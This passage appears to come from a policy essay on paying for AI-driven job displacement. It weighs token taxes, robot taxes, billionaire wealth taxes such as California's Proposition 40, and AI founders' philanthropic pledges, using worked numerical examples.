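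Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year. Casar doesn't think training is enough by itself, and in The New York Times' *The A.I. Token Tax* he compares relying on it during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic." The bill also authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects work, including cuts in pay and hours.

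At the starting rate of 3%, every $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion, enough to fund 60,000 jobs at $50,000 each. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, Bloomberg Government reports. Replacing a tenth of that with a 3% tax would require $6 trillion in AI revenue.

The starting rate would also do little to discourage employers from automating jobs. Casar's office says the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. But if $10,000 of AI replaces a worker earning $50,000, the tax adds at most $300, while the combined payroll tax on the worker was $7,650. The rate would have to be 76.5% to match that.

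The House sent the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee (U.S. Congress, 2026). Ro Khanna joined as a cosponsor on 20 August. The House has not voted on the bill, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, Casar will have to introduce it again.

### A tutoring class and a call centre

Etzioni supports a robot tax but would drop the token tax. In GeekWire, he compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes, arguing that tokens measure effort rather than job displacement. A calculus class with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, he writes, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use relatively few.

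Suppose 30 students each spend an hour with the tutor on each of 180 school days and use a billion tokens in total. At $2 per million tokens, the school pays $2,000. The call centre handles 400,000 calls a year at 1,000 tokens each, or 400 million tokens. Its owner pays a software company $1 per call, or $400,000 a year. The software company buys the tokens from an AI developer for $800. The 40 workers had each earned $50,000.

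| Tax | Tutoring class pays | Call centre pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per million tokens | $1,000 | $400 |
| 3% of the AI developer's revenue | $60 | $24 |
| 3% of what the school or business pays for AI | $60 | $12,000 |
| Payroll tax on each "unit of labour" | about $20,700 | $306,000 |

Etzioni is right about a tax per token, which takes more from the class than from the call centre. In this example, he is also right about a revenue tax that only the developer pays. But a tax on the $400,000 that the business spends takes more from the call centre, because that price reflects what the service is worth to an employer.

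Casar's bill would therefore overcome this objection only if it covered the software company as well as the developer. It might cover both, because it includes companies that sell access to foundation models or modify them, but much would depend on the Treasury's rules. Even then, $12,000 is only about 4% of the payroll tax the government loses on the 40 workers.

Gates's "unit of labour" tax would replace the full $306,000. But if tutoring were on the list of taxable tasks, the tax would also charge the school about $20,700, as if it had replaced 30 private tutors, even though it would not have hired them.

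The call centre's token use is also fairly low. If the model read a customer's account history during each call, it could easily use 10,000 tokens per call, and the call centre would use four times as many tokens as the class. The call centre would then pay more than the class under a tax per token, but only by chance.

### Falling prices

Etzioni also objects that tokens keep getting cheaper, and he warns against tying the safety net to a number that falls every year. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that matching the performance of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a 280-fold drop.

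A fixed tax per token would rise relative to the price as tokens became cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens would have been 5% of the price in 2022 and about 1,400% in 2024. Congress would have to keep cutting the rate to keep cheap models affordable.

Revenue from a percentage tax like Casar's depends on total spending on tokens. If the price halves and customers use three times as many tokens, the tax raises 50% more. Irwin and his co-authors compare this to Britain's use of coal, which rose in the 19th century as steam engines became more efficient. Many customers have also moved to better models instead of buying models like those of 2022 at a lower price.

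The objection is stronger when applied to a single job. If the price of AI that can do a $50,000 job falls from $20,000 to $2,000, a 3% tax on it drops from $600 to $60. The tax shrinks just as replacing the worker becomes much more attractive. Casar's rising rate would help only after unemployment rose, and it would have to reach 30% to collect $600 again.

### Laptops, private servers and foreign models

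Etzioni writes that "you can't collect" a token tax, because models now run on laptops and phones, and on servers in countries that won't cooperate. He expects the tax to fall on people who use American AI services and to make Chinese models look cheaper.

A company that replaces hundreds of people with AI can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer lets anyone run it, and put it on its own servers, so that no AI company sells it any tokens. Models that run on laptops are probably the smallest part of the problem, because replacing that many people is likely to require servers, and neither Gates nor Casar wants to tax someone who drafts emails with a small model on a laptop.

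Casar's bill covers this case by taxing the company that runs the model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. To enforce this, the government would have to find the model and then prove that it replaced workers, which is what made a tax on displaced workers' wages so difficult. Irwin and his co-authors regard privately run models as a core unsolved problem. They suggest research into a registry of advanced AI chips, which would show who has enough computing power to run large models.

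Foreign services are easier to tax because a government can charge tax where the customer is. Many countries already collect VAT this way from foreign companies that sell software and films. Irwin and his co-authors recommend the same approach for tokens, partly so that countries without AI companies also get some revenue. But an American firm could avoid a US tax on AI sales by hiring a call-centre contractor abroad that uses untaxed AI, because the firm would be importing a telephone service rather than buying AI.

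How much a tax helps Chinese models depends on the rate. A 3% tax would raise the price of a $5 American model to $5.15 per million tokens. Few customers who had turned down a Chinese model at $1 would switch to avoid paying another 15 cents. A 30% tax would add $1.50 and persuade more of them. Casar says he isn't interested in a "race to the bottom" with China, which explains why he would accept the risk of customers switching but doesn't make them less likely to switch.

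### What Etzioni would do instead

Etzioni wants Congress to tax labour and capital equally and spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of people who end up in worse-paid jobs. Casar's trigger misses these people because they have found work.

He also wants to pay for more carers. Half of home care aides make less than $34,900 a year, and the government expects the occupation to have about 765,000 openings annually until 2034. Etzioni would let machines cover the hours when no human carer is available. He discloses that he is on the board of the company behind ElliQ, an AI companion for older people.

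Gates's robot tax would also be hard to collect, because it needs a definition at least as much as a token tax does and he doesn't give one.

### What legislatures have done

In February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on rules for robotics. The resolution left out the robot tax (Stan, 2026, *How Bill Gates uses AI*). It only asked the European Commission to propose laws, so including the tax would not have enacted it. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the Parliament, called for a Europe-wide tax on AI in 2024 but admitted he was unsure how to design it. South Korea's 2017 "robot tax" was a cut in a tax credit, so it needed no new tax base.

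Local efforts in the United States are at an early stage. A California county wants businesses to pay a fee when robots replace workers, TechSpot reports. A county would have the same trouble as Congress in proving that a robot replaced a worker, and many businesses could avoid the fee by moving to a neighboring county.

Two candidates proposed token taxes in their 2026 campaigns. Tom Steyer, running for governor of California, wanted to charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process and put the money in a public investment fund. Mallory McMorrow, running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a fee she called modest, also a fraction of a cent per token, according to The AI Daily Brief.

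AI companies sell tokens by the million, so even a tax of a hundredth of a cent per token would come to $100 per million tokens. On a model that costs $5 per million, that is a 2,000% tax. A tax that added 10% to the price would be one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

U.S. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has drafted an excise tax on AI companies' revenue, Kumaresan (2026) reported in March in *AI Tax Coming?*. A separate measure would trigger a government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants AI companies to contribute to a fund for workers but has not said whether the contribution would be a tax.

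Other senators would tax data centres. The Tax Policy Center reports that Ron Wyden proposes an excise tax on them and Elizabeth Warren a fee on the electricity that large ones use. Electricity is much easier to measure than displaced labour, although Wamhoff and his co-authors note that some data centres generate their own power, which utility companies don't meter. But an electricity tax would treat a model that designs medicines the same as one that replaces paralegals, so it would do little to discourage employers from replacing people.

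Countries that tax American AI may also face retaliation from the United States. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and his co-authors think a group of countries acting together could resist that pressure better than a single country.

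## Whether billionaires can be taxed effectively

When Gates asks for "the ability to tax billionaires", he implies that governments do not fully have it. Governments collect a good deal of tax from the companies billionaires own, but income taxes raise little from fortunes held in shares.

### How a founder can gain $10 billion and owe no income tax

Suppose a founder starts the year with shares worth $20 billion. Their value rises by $10 billion during the year, and the founder sells none. The company pays no dividends and gives the founder a salary of $1. The founder is $10 billion richer but owes almost no income tax, because the gain is unrealised.

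If the founder sold $10 billion of shares, the federal tax would be about $2.4 billion. The top rate on such gains is 23.8%, including a surtax on investment income, according to the White House's *What Is the Average Federal Individual Income Tax Rate* (2021). But the founder decides when to sell, and so when to pay the tax. In 2007 Jeff Bezos's fortune grew by $3.8 billion and he paid no federal income tax, as ProPublica's *The Secret IRS Files* revealed.

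To spend $100 million, the founder could sell $131 million of shares and pay $31 million in tax, or borrow $100 million against the shares and pay perhaps $5 million a year in interest. The loan is not taxed because it is not income, and the founder keeps any further growth in the shares.

Borrowing probably gets more attention than it deserves. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) examined company filings for the state's four richest residents, Larry Page and Sergey Brin (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Their wealth rose by $723 billion between 2019 and 2025. They pledged only $3.1 billion of shares as security for loans, all of it by Zuckerberg in a single year, and their share sales turned just 1.6% of the increase into taxable gains. People this rich seldom need to convert much of their wealth into cash, so taxing their loans as income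 would have raised their income tax by only about a fifth.

If the founder dies without selling, no one owes income tax on the gain. Tax law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at the price on the day of death, so they can sell enough to repay the loan and have no gain to report. In his interview with Krugman, Ro Khanna listed this rule among those he would change.

The estate tax makes up for little of this, despite its top rate of 40%. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. When an unmarried person on the list died, the estate was on average only 39% of Forbes's estimate of their wealth, probably because rich families have many ways to undervalue assets. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed more than half of the estate, and the tax took 39% of the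 rest. At those rates, the founder's $30 billion becomes an estate of $11.7 billion, of which $5.3 billion is taxable, and the government collects about $2 billion, or 7% of the fortune. Married people can leave everything to a spouse tax-free, and their estates paid 0.8%.

### What the richest Americans pay

To measure all the taxes billionaires pay, Balkir and colleagues count a company's profits as its owners' income, even if it pays no dividends, and count its taxes as the owners' taxes. If a company makes $1 billion in profit and pays $180 million in tax, someone who owns 10% of it is counted as earning $100 million and paying $18 million in tax.

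On this basis, the richest 400 or so households paid 24% of their income in tax in 2018–2020, counting all taxes at every level of government. The population as a whole paid 30%, and people with very high salaries paid about 45%. The richest households also paid about 30% until 2017, when Congress cut the corporate tax rate and expanded write-offs.

David Splinter, an economist at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, estimates the rate for the richest at 38%. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sets out his main corrections. He adds 3 percentage points by removing some capital gains that he believes the researchers counted twice, and 3 more for state and local taxes that he thinks are missing from the data. The largest correction, 8 points, is for family wealth attributed to one person. Forbes may list one person as having $8 billion when half of it belongs to siblings and children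 who file their own tax returns. Dividing that person's taxes by the whole family's income makes the rate look too low.

Splinter also counts government benefits as income, which lowers the average American's tax rate from 30% to 25%. He therefore estimates that the richest pay a rate 13 percentage points above average, while Balkir and colleagues estimate that they pay 6 points below average.

The family correction is reasonable in principle, but it can't explain the results for the richest Californians, because Boll and colleagues worked from each person's own shareholdings. They found that the four men paid 19.5% of their income in all taxes from 2019 to 2025, which is below even Splinter's figure for the average American. But the four own enormous stakes in technology companies and are not typical of the 400.

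The two sides disagree less about how billionaires compare with highly paid workers. In his summary in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), Splinter accepts that the 400 wealthiest pay a lower rate than the top 0.01% by income, who pay 45%. He calls this unsurprising because the tax system targets income, not wealth. Whichever method is right, a surgeon or lawyer with a very high salary probably pays a higher rate than a billionaire.

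All these rates leave out most of the rise in share prices. When Balkir and colleagues counted the whole increase in wealth as income, the richest paid 21.2% over 2010–2019 and the population paid 21.5%, so the gap almost vanished. The AI boom has since pushed share prices up much faster than profits. The four Californians paid taxes equal to only 3.8% of their gains between 2019 and 2025.

Splinter's rate rises to 59% if he counts yearly gifts to charity as taxes, and to 73% if he also counts gifts at death. These gifts don't count for Gates's purposes, since he wants money that governments can rely on.

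### Taxes that would reach the founder

The most direct option is an annual wealth tax. Saez and Zucman (2026) analysed Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 5% annual tax on the wealth of households worth more than $1 billion. America's 938 billionaires owned about $8.2 trillion in January. If they avoided a tenth of the tax, it would raise $368 billion in the first year, about a fifth of what payroll taxes bring in, and $4.4 trillion over a decade. After 15 years, a fortune would be less than half as large as it would have been without the tax.

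Assuming only 10% avoidance looks optimistic, given that the estate tax reaches just 39% of unmarried billionaires' estimated wealth. If a wealth tax reached the same share, it would raise about $160 billion. Saez and Zucman reply that there are so few billionaires that tax officials could audit each one carefully. Shares in listed companies are also easy to value. But private businesses made up more than half of the wealth of the top 400 in 2018–2020, and their owners have more room to dispute what they are worth.

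President Biden proposed a minimum tax under which people worth more than $100 million would pay at least 25% of their income, counting unrealised gains as income. The first bill would have covered all the gains they had built up in the past, and they could have spread it over nine years. Congress could instead tax only each year's new gains, or wait until the owner dies and then either tax the gains or collect more from the estate.

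The table applies each design to the founder, whose whole $30 billion is an unrealised gain.

| Tax | Amount | When the founder or heirs pay |
|---|---|---|
| Present income tax | $0 | Only after a sale |
| 5% annual wealth tax | $1.5 billion | Every year, while the fortune stays at $30 billion |
| 5% one-time wealth tax | $1.5 billion | Once, possibly in instalments |
| 23.8% tax on the year's unrealised gain | $2.4 billion | That year |
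| 25% minimum tax, including past gains | $7.5 billion | Over nine years |
| 23.8% tax on all gains at death | $7.1 billion | At death |
| Estate tax as unmarried billionaires' estates have paid it | About $2 billion | At death |

Taxes at death would be the simplest to run, because estates already have to value their assets. But most founders of AI companies are young, so a government that needs money for displaced workers in the 2030s might not collect it until the 2070s.

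Fast-changing prices complicate taxes collected during an owner's life. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $965 billion in May. A 1% stake rose from $3.8 billion to more than $9 billion in under four months. If the government taxed that gain and the shares then fell back, it would have to give a refund or a credit against later gains. A wealth tax needs no refund because the bill falls with the fortune, but the owner owes it even in years when they lose money.

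Billionaires may also lack the cash to pay the tax. A founder who owes $1.5 billion may have to sell shares and lose some control of the company. Paying in shares, as Sanders proposes for AI companies, would remove the need for cash, but the founder would still lose some control unless the government gave up its votes.

### California's Proposition 40

California came close to testing a wealth tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged a one-time tax of 5%, payable over five years, on billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. It would have covered what they owned anywhere in the world on 31 December that year, apart from property they held directly and most pensions.

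The tax covered the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion. To avoid a sudden jump, the rate rose gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, more than half of the $100 million they had above $1 billion.

SEIU-UHW, a healthcare workers' union, wrote the measure to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut in 2025. According to the California Secretary of State's voter guide, 90% of the tax revenue would have gone to health care and the rest to education, food assistance and administering the tax. The union expected the state to lose about $100 billion in federal money over five years and the tax to raise roughly the same amount.

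Boll and colleagues tested that forecast under several assumptions. Saez, one of the three, had given the campaign unpaid advice on designing the tax.

| Assumption | Wealth tax revenue | Income tax lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires on the Forbes list avoid 10% of the tax | $104 billion | $0.15 billion |
| The state also finds billionaires whom Forbes missed | $128 billion | $0.19 billion |
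| Page and three others had left in time, and Brin, Zuckerberg and another leave later | $89 billion | $0.51 billion |
| The state finds the missing billionaires, and all seven leave | $115 billion | $0.56 billion |

The missing billionaires are a statistical inference. Among the very rich, the average fortune above any threshold is usually a fixed multiple of that threshold, about 4.5 times in California. The Forbes list fits this pattern above $4.5 billion but has too few people below that level, which suggests that it omits about 370 Californians worth between $1 billion and $4.5 billion. The state would have had to find these people to tax them, so the first and third rows are safer guides.

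Share prices alone could have changed the amount raised considerably. In the first half of 2026, California billionaires' total wealth ranged from $1.93 trillion to $2.35 trillion, enough to shift the first forecast from $87 billion to $106 billion. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) called the amount "very hard to predict" and forecast only tens of billions of dollars.

### Whether the tax would have cost more than it raised

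Critics argued that the state would permanently lose income tax in exchange for a one-time payment. Jared Walczak estimated the loss at $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion a year, including the wider effects of billionaires' departures, according to the California Tax Foundation's *Proposition 40 White Paper Describes Wealth Tax Measure’s Drafting Errors*. Joshua Rauh, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and his co-authors concluded that the measure would leave the state worse off overall. The Legislative Analyst’s Office estimated a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in its final analysis, *Proposition 40* (2026).

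The comparison depends on how long the loss lasts. A permanent loss of *L* dollars a year is worth *L*/*r* today, where *r* is the discount rate. Rauh and his co-authors used 1.5%, which makes each $1 billion a year worth $67 billion. At that rate, Walczak's loss is worth at least $235 billion, far more than the tax would raise. Boll's $0.51 billion a year is worth $34 billion, so the tax would still raise much more than the state lost. At a discount rate of 5%, even Walczak's figures are worth only $71 billion to $90 billion, close to the revenue in the third row of the table.

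Boll and colleagues object that a one-time tax gives people no reason to stay away permanently. That holds only if billionaires believe the tax won't be repeated, and the economists accept that passing the measure would have made later wealth taxes more likely.

They are more convincing on how little income tax is at stake. Walczak assumed that the richest Californians' taxable income was 2.25% of their wealth, the average for American billionaires in 2018–2020. According to company filings, the share was 0.38% in 2025 for Brin, Page and Zuckerberg, so Walczak overstated the tax on their company wealth about sixfold. All of California's billionaires pay roughly $3 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4% of what the tax raises. Walczak's estimated losses are larger than that, so the state would also have to lose a great deal of tax from other people when the billionaires left.

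The California Budget & Policy Center's *New Analysis* raised the more basic problem that the money was temporary. Patients would still need health care after the five years ended. A one-time tax is better suited to a temporary need, such as retraining people during a sudden change in the job market, than to a permanent safety net.

### Who left, and who didn't

The union published the final text on 26 November 2025, about five weeks before the residence date, to give billionaires little time to move. California requires people who leave to cut most of their personal and business ties, so buying a house in Florida isn't enough. Page has reportedly spent most of his time in Florida since late December. Boll and colleagues think he is the only one of the state's four richest residents who might have persuaded the authorities that he left in time. Brin reportedly divides his time between Nevada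 and California. The investor Peter Thiel and Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick appear to have cut their ties to California.

Because the measure failed, the state gets no wealth tax from these people and may also lose their income tax. Page and Brin's income tax on their Google wealth averaged about $128 million a year.

Investors did not follow them. California start-ups attracted 82% of American start-up investment in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 48% from 2006 to 2024. Most of the increase went to a few AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have raised enormous sums anyway. The proposal did not stop the AI boom, but it may still have affected smaller companies.

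Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, and made an arrangement with Meta that would let him pay the tax without losing his stake in the company, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Huang said in January he was fine with whatever taxes the state chose. His fortune exceeds $100 billion, so he would have owed more than $5 billion, or at least $1 billion a year for five years. His state income tax on his Nvidia wealth has averaged $45 million a year.

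Brin took the opposite view and gave more than $100 million to the campaign against the measure. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also gave a large sum. These amounts were small compared with the tax at stake. Page and Brin, who together own almost a quarter of California billionaires' wealth, would have owed around $28 billion.

### The vote

Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the measure, more than ten times what its supporters spent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed it, as did Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association, which usually side with Democrats. In June the union behind the measure offered to reduce the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office said the tax would still be fundamentally flawed.

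Voters rejected Proposition 40 on 3 November. When the Associated Press called the result six days later, 52.8% had voted against it and 47.2% in favour. The state has until 11 December to publish certified figures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026). Most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 and over opposed it.

On the same day, voters narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. It led by 2.6 percentage points with about 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). Billionaires provided most of its funding, about $159 million, but the campaign presented it as protection for ordinary people's pensions and retirement accounts, according to *California billionaires faced down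 a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). State lawmakers can't override it. The union wants to try again in 2028, but voters would have to undo the ban first or in the same measure.

Californians did support another tax on the rich, voting to extend indefinitely a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado's adopted an 8.4% rate on income above the same level, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Opponents spent far less in those states, which may partly explain the results. But all three measures tax income, so the founder with a $1 salary and $30 billion in shares would owe nothing extra under any of them.

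### Whether rich people leave

Some rich people do move to avoid tax. The economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that state estate taxes, which took an average of about 8% of a billionaire's wealth, reduced the number of Forbes 400 members who died in a state by 35%. They nonetheless concluded that an estate tax raises more than it costs in the great majority of states. Older people who no longer run a company are freer to move than founders in the middle of the AI boom.

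The best evidence on annual wealth taxes comes from Europe. In Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate, raising the wealth tax by one percentage point eventually reduces the wealth people report by 43%. People moving away account for about a quarter of that drop, or roughly 10%. The figure for moves to Madrid, the only Spanish region that did not impose the tax, is similar at 8% to 10%, although some of the people counted as moving probably just claimed to live in a second home there.

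Moving abroad is harder than moving to another Swiss canton. Using Swedish and Danish records, Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues estimated that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2% in the long run. Even so, several of Norway's richest residents moved to Switzerland after Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1% in 2022, and the Norwegian government later tightened its tax on people who leave.

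A simple formula turns these results into revenue. Let *W* be billionaires' wealth without the tax, *t* the yearly rate, and *s* the strength of the response, so that *s* = 10 means an extra point shrinks the taxable wealth by about 10%. Revenue is then

*tW* × exp(−*st*),

which is highest when *t* = 1/*s*. Boll and colleagues count only people who move, set *s* at 10, and find that California could keep raising the rate to about 10% before revenue fell. That is far beyond anything the Swiss or Spanish data cover. If people responded as strongly as they do in Switzerland, counting every way of reporting less wealth, *s* would be 43 and revenue would peak at a rate of only 2.3%.

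| Yearly tax on $2.3 trillion | Revenue if people only move (*s* = 10) | Revenue with the full Swiss response (*s* = 43) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $21 billion | $15 billion |
| 2% | $38 billion | $19 billion |
| 5% | $70 billion | $13 billion |

A 1% tax raises a reasonable amount in both columns. A 5% tax raises a lot if the law leaves few ways to hide or undervalue wealth, but less than a 1% tax if the law leaves as many as Switzerland's does. At high rates, therefore, how tightly a government writes and enforces the rules matters more than whether a few famous people leave.

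The calculation leaves out the fact that a yearly tax shrinks fortunes over time. California's billionaires have been on the Forbes list for an average of about 15 years, weighted by wealth. After accounting for both moves and 15 years of tax, Boll and colleagues estimate that a 3.8% rate would raise the most money.

### Europe's wealth taxes and the French vote

Twelve OECD countries had wealth taxes in 1990, but only four did by 2017. Boll and colleagues point out that most of the European taxes exempted business assets if the owner helped to run the business. Those assets are most of what billionaires own, so the taxes fell mainly on people who were merely well off. Their failure is a good argument against exemptions, but weaker evidence against a tax like Proposition 40, which had few of them.

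European billionaires often pay a smaller share of their income in tax than American ones do. Balkir and colleagues cite estimates of less than 20% in the Netherlands and about the same in Sweden and Norway. Rich Europeans can avoid income tax on dividends by keeping them in a personal holding company. The United States has heavily penalised that arrangement since the 1930s.

Zucman proposed a way around this in France. Anyone worth more than €100 million would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, and people who already paid that much would owe nothing more. For a fortune that earns 6% a year, this is equivalent to a minimum income tax of about 33%. Zucman expected it to raise around €20 billion a year, while some other French economists expected only about €5 billion because they thought more people would avoid it.

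The National Assembly passed the tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June. When it returned to the Assembly that October as part of the budget, members voted it down 228 to 172. AI came up in the debate because the founders of Mistral, France's leading AI company, were rich on paper but did not have the cash to pay. Zucman suggested that they could pay in shares. France never collected the tax, so whether it would have worked remains untested.

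### The constitutional question

A national wealth tax in the United States faces a legal obstacle that a state tax does not. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. If two states with equal populations each had to contribute $10 billion, the rate would be 1% in a state whose billionaires own $1 trillion and 100% in a state whose billionaires own $10 billion.

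The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempts income taxes from this rule. Supporters of a wealth tax argue that the founders meant "direct" taxes to cover little more than land taxes and a fixed tax per person. Opponents point to an 1895 decision in which the Supreme Court used a broader definition to strike down an income tax. The Court has never ruled on a federal tax on everything a person owns.

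In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, even though those companies had not paid out their profits. The majority said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax a rise in the value of property. Four of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions indicating that income must be realised before Congress can tax it without dividing the tax among the states. Biden's minimum tax, like a wealth tax, would therefore be at risk.

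The estate tax is much safer legally, because the Court has long treated it as a tax on passing property to someone else. Congress could also end the reset at death by making heirs use the founder's original purchase price when they sell. That would be an ordinary tax on a realised gain, although heirs could put it off for as long as they kept the shares. These designs are the most likely to survive in court, but they are also the slowest to raise money.

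### What California's vote means for a national tax

The main objection to Proposition 40 was that billionaires would move to another state, but they can't escape a federal tax that way. American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live. Those who give up their citizenship must pay an exit tax, which treats them as if they had sold everything they own. Newsom relied on this difference between state and federal taxes when he opposed a state wealth tax but supported a national minimum tax.

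However, the exit tax is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. If 80% of a fortune is unrealised gains, a 23.8% tax on those gains takes about 19% of the fortune. Sanders's annual tax would take about as much in four years. A billionaire who expected to pay it for longer would save money by renouncing citizenship, so Congress would need to pair Sanders's tax with a much higher exit tax. A 1% wealth tax would take about 21 years to cost as much, and far fewer people would find it worthwhile to leave.

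Other problems would be just as serious for a federal tax as for California's. Officials would still have to value private companies, and founders would still have to find the cash to pay. Opponents could also spend as heavily on congressional elections as they did in heavily Democratic California, where the tax lost by fewer than six points. The Proposition 42 campaign, though the measure does not bind Congress, showed that voters can come to see a tax on about 250 billionaires as a threat to their own retirement savings.

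## How much philanthropy can cover

Gates objects to relying on philanthropy because giving is voluntary. The amounts given are also too small, at least if AI displaces as many people as he expects. Governments may still be tempted to rely on it because taxes on billionaires are hard to pass and collect.

The Gates Foundation has given away more than $100 billion since 2000. The foundation's *The road to 2045* describes its plan to spend another $200 billion and close by the end of 2045. Fortune (2025) reported that the money would come from the foundation's $77 billion endowment, investment returns and most of Gates's remaining fortune. When he announced the plan, Gates wrote that the exact total would depend on markets and inflation. For now, the foundation has set its budget at $9 billion a year.

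All American charitable giving totalled $617.20 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Social Security, the American state pension and disability programme, costs roughly $1.6 trillion a year. Unemployment insurance costs far less while few people are out of work.

| | Amount | How long it would pay for Social Security |
|---|---|---|
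| Gates Foundation, one year | $9 billion | 2 days |
| Unemployment insurance, one year of low unemployment | About $35 billion | 8 days |
| Gates Foundation, whole plan to 2045 | $200 billion | 46 days |
| All American charitable giving in 2025 | $617 billion | 141 days |

Most of that $617 billion already has other uses. Religious organisations received $152 billion and education $92 billion, while human services, which include food banks and shelters, received just under $100 billion.

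Unemployment insurance looks more affordable, but its cost can jump. In fiscal year 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses and Congress raised benefits, it cost more than $450 billion, which the government borrowed. A foundation covering that cost would have needed more than twice what the Gates Foundation plans to spend in 20 years.

If AI pushed American unemployment from 4% to 10%, the second level in Anthropic's policy framework, about 10 million more people would be out of work. If the Gates Foundation divided its entire budget among them, each would get $900 a year, less than 2% of a $50,000 salary. Replacing half of that salary for all of them would cost $250 billion a year, about 40% of everything Americans give to charity.

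Philanthropy could cover much more of the need if AI displaced fewer workers. AI could already have displaced 300,000 people without a visible rise in unemployment, and $9 billion a year would give each of them $30,000 annually. The argument that philanthropy is too small therefore depends on Gates's forecast about jobs. His point that giving is voluntary doesn't depend on that forecast, because people who qualify for unemployment insurance have a legal right to it but not to a grant.

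### What AI founders have promised and paid

Gates puts his hopes in a young and "very enlightened group" of donors, and AI has made some young people rich enough to give a lot. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports an estimate made in May by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is about what unemployment insurance costs in a year of low unemployment. Shared among 10 million displaced workers, it would come to $3,700 each.

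Most of this money is still in unsold shares. The table values Anthropic's shares at $83 each, the price in its November initial public offering. The figures for Anthropic come mainly from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| | Promised or held | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion pledged | Recipients and timing undecided |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion in shares | No timetable for payments |
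| Anthropic's employees, with company matching | About $66 billion pledged | Most shares locked up until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 | $41 million granted in 2025, several hundred million dollars paid in 2026 |

The founders can revoke their pledges, and they must hold most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one of them would soon donate to the federal investment accounts for children, but that would be a small part of the $112 billion.

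The value of the pledge also changes quickly. Sataua valued it at about $79 billion in October, using the latest private share price, but it would be worth around $160 billion at the price on 4 December. If AI companies were making enormous profits by replacing workers, their shares would probably be worth more, and the founders could give more when people needed it. But if investors lost confidence in AI, the pledge would shrink while construction workers and engineers were losing their jobs, whereas a government can borrow in either case.

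The Public Benefit Fund comes closest to a safety net, because Anthropic says it could pay money directly to particular groups, including workers affected by AI. If it paid out 5% of its $70 billion each year, that would be $3.5 billion a year. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits. It has also pledged $50 million to a fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, whose first grants totaled $500,000.

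OpenAI's foundation differs because its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, not a gift from the founders. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since the company restructured. The foundation granted $41 million in 2025, about 0.02% of its year-end assets. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it has a different legal status.

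The 2025 figure is a little unfair, because the foundation began that year with only $14 million and acquired its present stake in October. It has since approved $1 billion in grants within eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It is unclear how much will go to displaced workers. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the foundation's chair, Taylor, lists jobs among its priorities, but the largest commitment, $25 billion, is for curing diseases and preparing society for the risks of AI. In October the foundation gave $50 million to 163 local nonprofits for community services, the arts and journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

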